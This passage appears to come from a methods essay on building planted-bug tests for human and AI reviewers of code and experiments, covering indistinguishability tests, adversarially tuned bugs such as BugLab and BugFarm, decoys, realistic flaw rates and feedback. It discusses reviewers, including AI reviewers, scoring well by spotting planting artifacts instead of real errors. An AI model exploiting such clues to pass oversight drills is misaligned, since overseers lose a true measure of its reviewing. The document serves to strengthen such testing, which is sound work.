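which gives 50% to 60%. The participants may therefore have been guessing or may have had a modest ability to recognize planted bugs. The true interval is probably wider, because each person gave about 34 answers and some people are better judges than others. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.02, the interval would run from 49% to 62%.

A small test can easily make planted bugs seem more realistic than they are. If experts trying to tell planted bugs from real ones get 58 of 100 answers right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 48% to 68%. This range includes chance (50%), so someone might report that the experts could not tell the difference. But it also includes 65%, which would mean that the planted bugs contain a clue that helps experts identify them.

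Qi and colleagues addressed this by deciding in advance that a result would count as close enough to chance only if the whole 90% interval lay between 45% and 55%. The main results for both judges met this condition, but Pham and colleagues' results would not. If judges are guessing, an organizer needs about 860 independent answers for an 80% chance of passing this test. Asking the same five experts about the same 40 bugs repeatedly would not produce that many independent answers.

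A trained classifier can make many more judgements than people can and may find clues that nobody thought of. The organizer can also train it on one feature at a time. If it reaches 80% using only file dates, the dates need fixing. But training requires hundreds of confirmed real errors, which few laboratories have.

Judges can score close to chance on average even when a few planted bugs contain an obvious clue. Suppose one planted bug in ten has a comment that gives it away, and judges otherwise guess. In paired comparisons, they will be correct on the 10% of pairs with the comment and on half of the remaining 90%, for a total of 55%. The organizer should therefore ask judges for their reasons and look closely at the answers they were most confident about.

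### Why passing is not enough and failing may not matter

Planted bugs can be hard to tell from real errors and still be easier to find. Suppose 60% of planted bugs are easy, compared with 50% of real errors, and a reviewer catches 90% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones, of either kind. The reviewer then detects 58% of planted bugs and 50% of real errors. Given equal numbers of each, a judge who labels every easy error as planted and every hard one as real would be right only 55% of the time.

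The accuracy of the best possible judge limits how far apart a reviewer's detection rates for planted and real errors can be. If this judge sees everything the reviewer sees, labels errors one at a time, and has accuracy A, the two rates can differ by at most 2A − 1, which is 10 percentage points when A is 55%. Real judges are not this good, so their accuracy does not establish the limit.

Reviewers can evidently find many planted bugs that a classifier does not recognize as planted. McAleese and colleagues looked at the 10% of cases in which their largest classifier was most confidently wrong about whether someone had tampered with the code. The AI critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of those cases.

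Matching the errors beforehand also removes differences that matter for the overall detection rate. Inverted conditions, such as running a step only when a value is missing rather than present, make up 688 of the 1,300 bugs in *WitnessGym*. Qi and colleagues matched bugs partly by type, so the judges could not use this imbalance. They state that their test does not show that the planted and historical bugs have the same overall distribution.

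Failing the test may be harmless if reviewers never use the clue that distinguishes planted bugs from real ones. For example, a classifier might recognize 95% of planted bugs because their lines end with an extra space, but the reviewers' editor doesn't display it. Judges also know that some bugs are planted and look for signs of it, while a reviewer may be concentrating on the experiment.

An organizer can test whether a clue matters by removing it from a random half of the planted bugs and comparing detection rates. If reviewers find 70% of the bugs with the clue and 50% of those without, the clue is inflating the score. Detecting a difference of ten points reliably takes about 390 reviews of each version, so the test is practical mainly for AI reviewers. The organizer should repeat it after any training with feedback, because reviewers may learn to use a clue they previously ignored.

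### Bugs tuned to escape detection

One way to avoid planting obvious bugs is to keep only those that a detector misses. BugLab, by Allamanis and colleagues, does this by training two neural networks against each other. One learns to find and repair planted bugs, and the other learns to choose bugs that the first gets wrong.

This makes the bugs harder but does not make them typical. The table compares the bugs BugLab selected with the real bugs the researchers collected.

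| Kind of bug | Share of real bugs | Share of BugLab's bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 54% | 43% |
| Wrong comparison | 17% | 7% |
| Swapped arguments | 12% | 24% |
| Wrong number or true/false value | 4% | 12% |

Some of the BugLab edits that were hardest to detect did not introduce bugs. Python's `find` method returns −1 when it finds no match and never returns anything lower, so replacing `== -1` with `<= -1` changes nothing. Similarly, a program that retries a failed download twice instead of once is not necessarily wrong. A detector cannot learn to recognize such edits as errors, so rewarding a bug generator for escaping detection favors them.

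Mahmud encountered the same problem with hardware code written by one model. Most reviewing models appeared to miss 30–50% of its supposed errors, but all of these apparent misses came from three designs that worked correctly and failed their tests because of a simulator quirk.

BugFarm, described in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023), targets a different weakness. It measures which statements in a function least influence how a language model represents the code, then has another model plant bugs only in those statements. Detectors trained on a second tool's bugs missed up to 59% of BugFarm's bugs, compared with 42% of a third tool's.

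People do not necessarily overlook the statements that least influence a model. In one of the researchers' examples, BugFarm replaces the object that a function should build with an empty value, then makes the function return an empty value. Their trained detector missed this, but a programmer would probably notice quickly that the function can't return anything useful. BugFarm also never deletes a statement, although missing steps are common among agents' errors.

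Ibrahimzada and colleagues also asked 97 people to label 300 planted edits that had passed the programs' tests. The participants found it harder to tell whether an edit was a bug or a harmless change when it came from BugFarm than when it came from the other tools. This measures how difficult the edits are to judge but not how realistic they are, because the researchers did not ask whether a programmer would make such a mistake.

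Tuned bugs can still be useful for training. In experiments by He and colleagues, a network trained only on BugLab's bugs raised about as many false alarms per correct alarm as a network trained on random bugs, or more. But after both had further training on real bugs, the network that started with BugLab found 32% of real wrong operators, compared with 12% for the other. BugLab didn't help with wrong variables, of which both networks found about 1%.

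### Decoys and rewritten code

A decoy is a harmless edit with the same outward features as a planted bug. Suppose an experiment contains one planted bug and four decoys, each with a comment justifying the change. A reviewer who reports every such comment will be wrong four times out of five. Decoys work only if the organizer counts false alarms, and even then the reviewer can use the comments to narrow the search from hundreds of lines to five places. It is therefore better to remove a clue from the planted bugs when possible and use decoys for clues that are difficult to remove.

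Rewriting the surrounding code can hide a break in style. After planting the bugs, an organizer could have one model rewrite every file in full, including the clean ones, so that the rewriting doesn't reveal which files contain bugs. Qi and colleagues' experiments show that changing the surrounding code can also affect how hard a bug is to expose. They made between one and ten changes to the code around a bug, such as adding helper functions or passing data through more steps, and checked that the bug remained. The best agent wrote a test that exposed the bug in 80% of cases after one change and 59% after ten. The average edit grew from 65 lines to 244.

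The agents in that experiment already knew where the bug was, so the effect on finding bugs could be different. Still, an organizer should rewrite only as much as needed to remove the clue, then check that the result looks like the agent's code. Layers of helper functions could easily look more suspicious than the break in style they were added to hide.

### Varied sources and realistic rates

When planted bugs come from several sources, reviewers gain less from learning the patterns of any one source. An organizer could combine bugs written by two language models and a human expert with transplanted agent errors. Reviewers may still learn all four styles, so the organizer should reserve one source for testing and leave it out of training.

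The results should be compared with the reviewers' scores before training. Suppose their detection rate rises from 50% to 80% on the familiar sources and from 40% to 45% on the new one. The new source was harder from the start, so the relevant comparison is between the gains of 30 and 5 points. Most of the improvement is specific to the familiar sources. The reviewers may have learned to spot clues left by the planting, or they may have learned about kinds of error that the new source does not contain. Both sets should therefore have a similar mix of errors.

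Varying the number of bugs per experiment means reviewers no longer benefit from expecting exactly one. If the organizer plants an average of one bug per experiment and assigns each bug to an experiment at random, about 37% of the experiments will have none, 37% will have one and 26% will have more. Reviewers should know that the number varies but not how many bugs a particular experiment has.

Planting bugs at a realistic rate solves only part of the problem. When He and colleagues further trained their wrong-variable detector on planted bugs at a realistic rate, its alarms became more reliable, but further training on real bugs at the same rate worked much better.

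| Training | Alarms that were right | Real bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs in half of all programs | 3% | 35% |
| Then planted bugs at a realistic rate | 36% | 6% |
| Then real bugs at a realistic rate instead | 65% | 14% |

Testing reviewers at a realistic flaw rate also takes many reviews. If one experiment in 20 has a serious flaw, measuring a detection rate with 100 flaws requires 2,000 reviews. A laboratory can gather these reviews during ordinary work by occasionally planting a bug, provided someone removes it before anyone relies on the result. A smaller laboratory could run its main test at a higher flaw rate and use a few weeks at the realistic rate to check how much the detection rate drops.

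### Feedback and explanations

Reviewers cannot easily learn the clue that marks a bug as planted if nobody tells them which of their reports were right. An organizer can withhold feedback during a test and use each planted bug only once. But withholding feedback removes the main benefit of training, so practice and measurement should use separate sets of bugs. During practice, the feedback should focus on how the error affects the experiment. After a drill on leakage, for example, the reviewer could trace the same problem in a real agent's work, where that clue is absent.

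Requiring reviewers to explain the defect prevents them from getting credit for a lucky guess. Mahmud checked all 1,309 cases in which a model had correctly called a design faulty. Two other models compared each explanation with the defect, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation that appeared to describe a nonexistent defect. In 94% of the cases, the model had identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty designs faulty and correctly explained the defect in only 41%.

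A good explanation of a problem in an experiment should state what is wrong, which result it affects and how someone could confirm it. For example, "these 200 patients appear in both the training and test sets, so the test accuracy is too high" would be enough, but "the data split looks suspicious" would not.

A reviewer's explanation of a bug doesn't show how they found it. Someone might notice a strange comment, study the line below it and then explain the bug perfectly. Without that comment, the same person might never have looked at that line in an agent's real work. The organizer can check by recording which files reviewers open and in what order. If reviewers go straight to the planted line in most drills but search widely when the error is real, they are probably following a clue.
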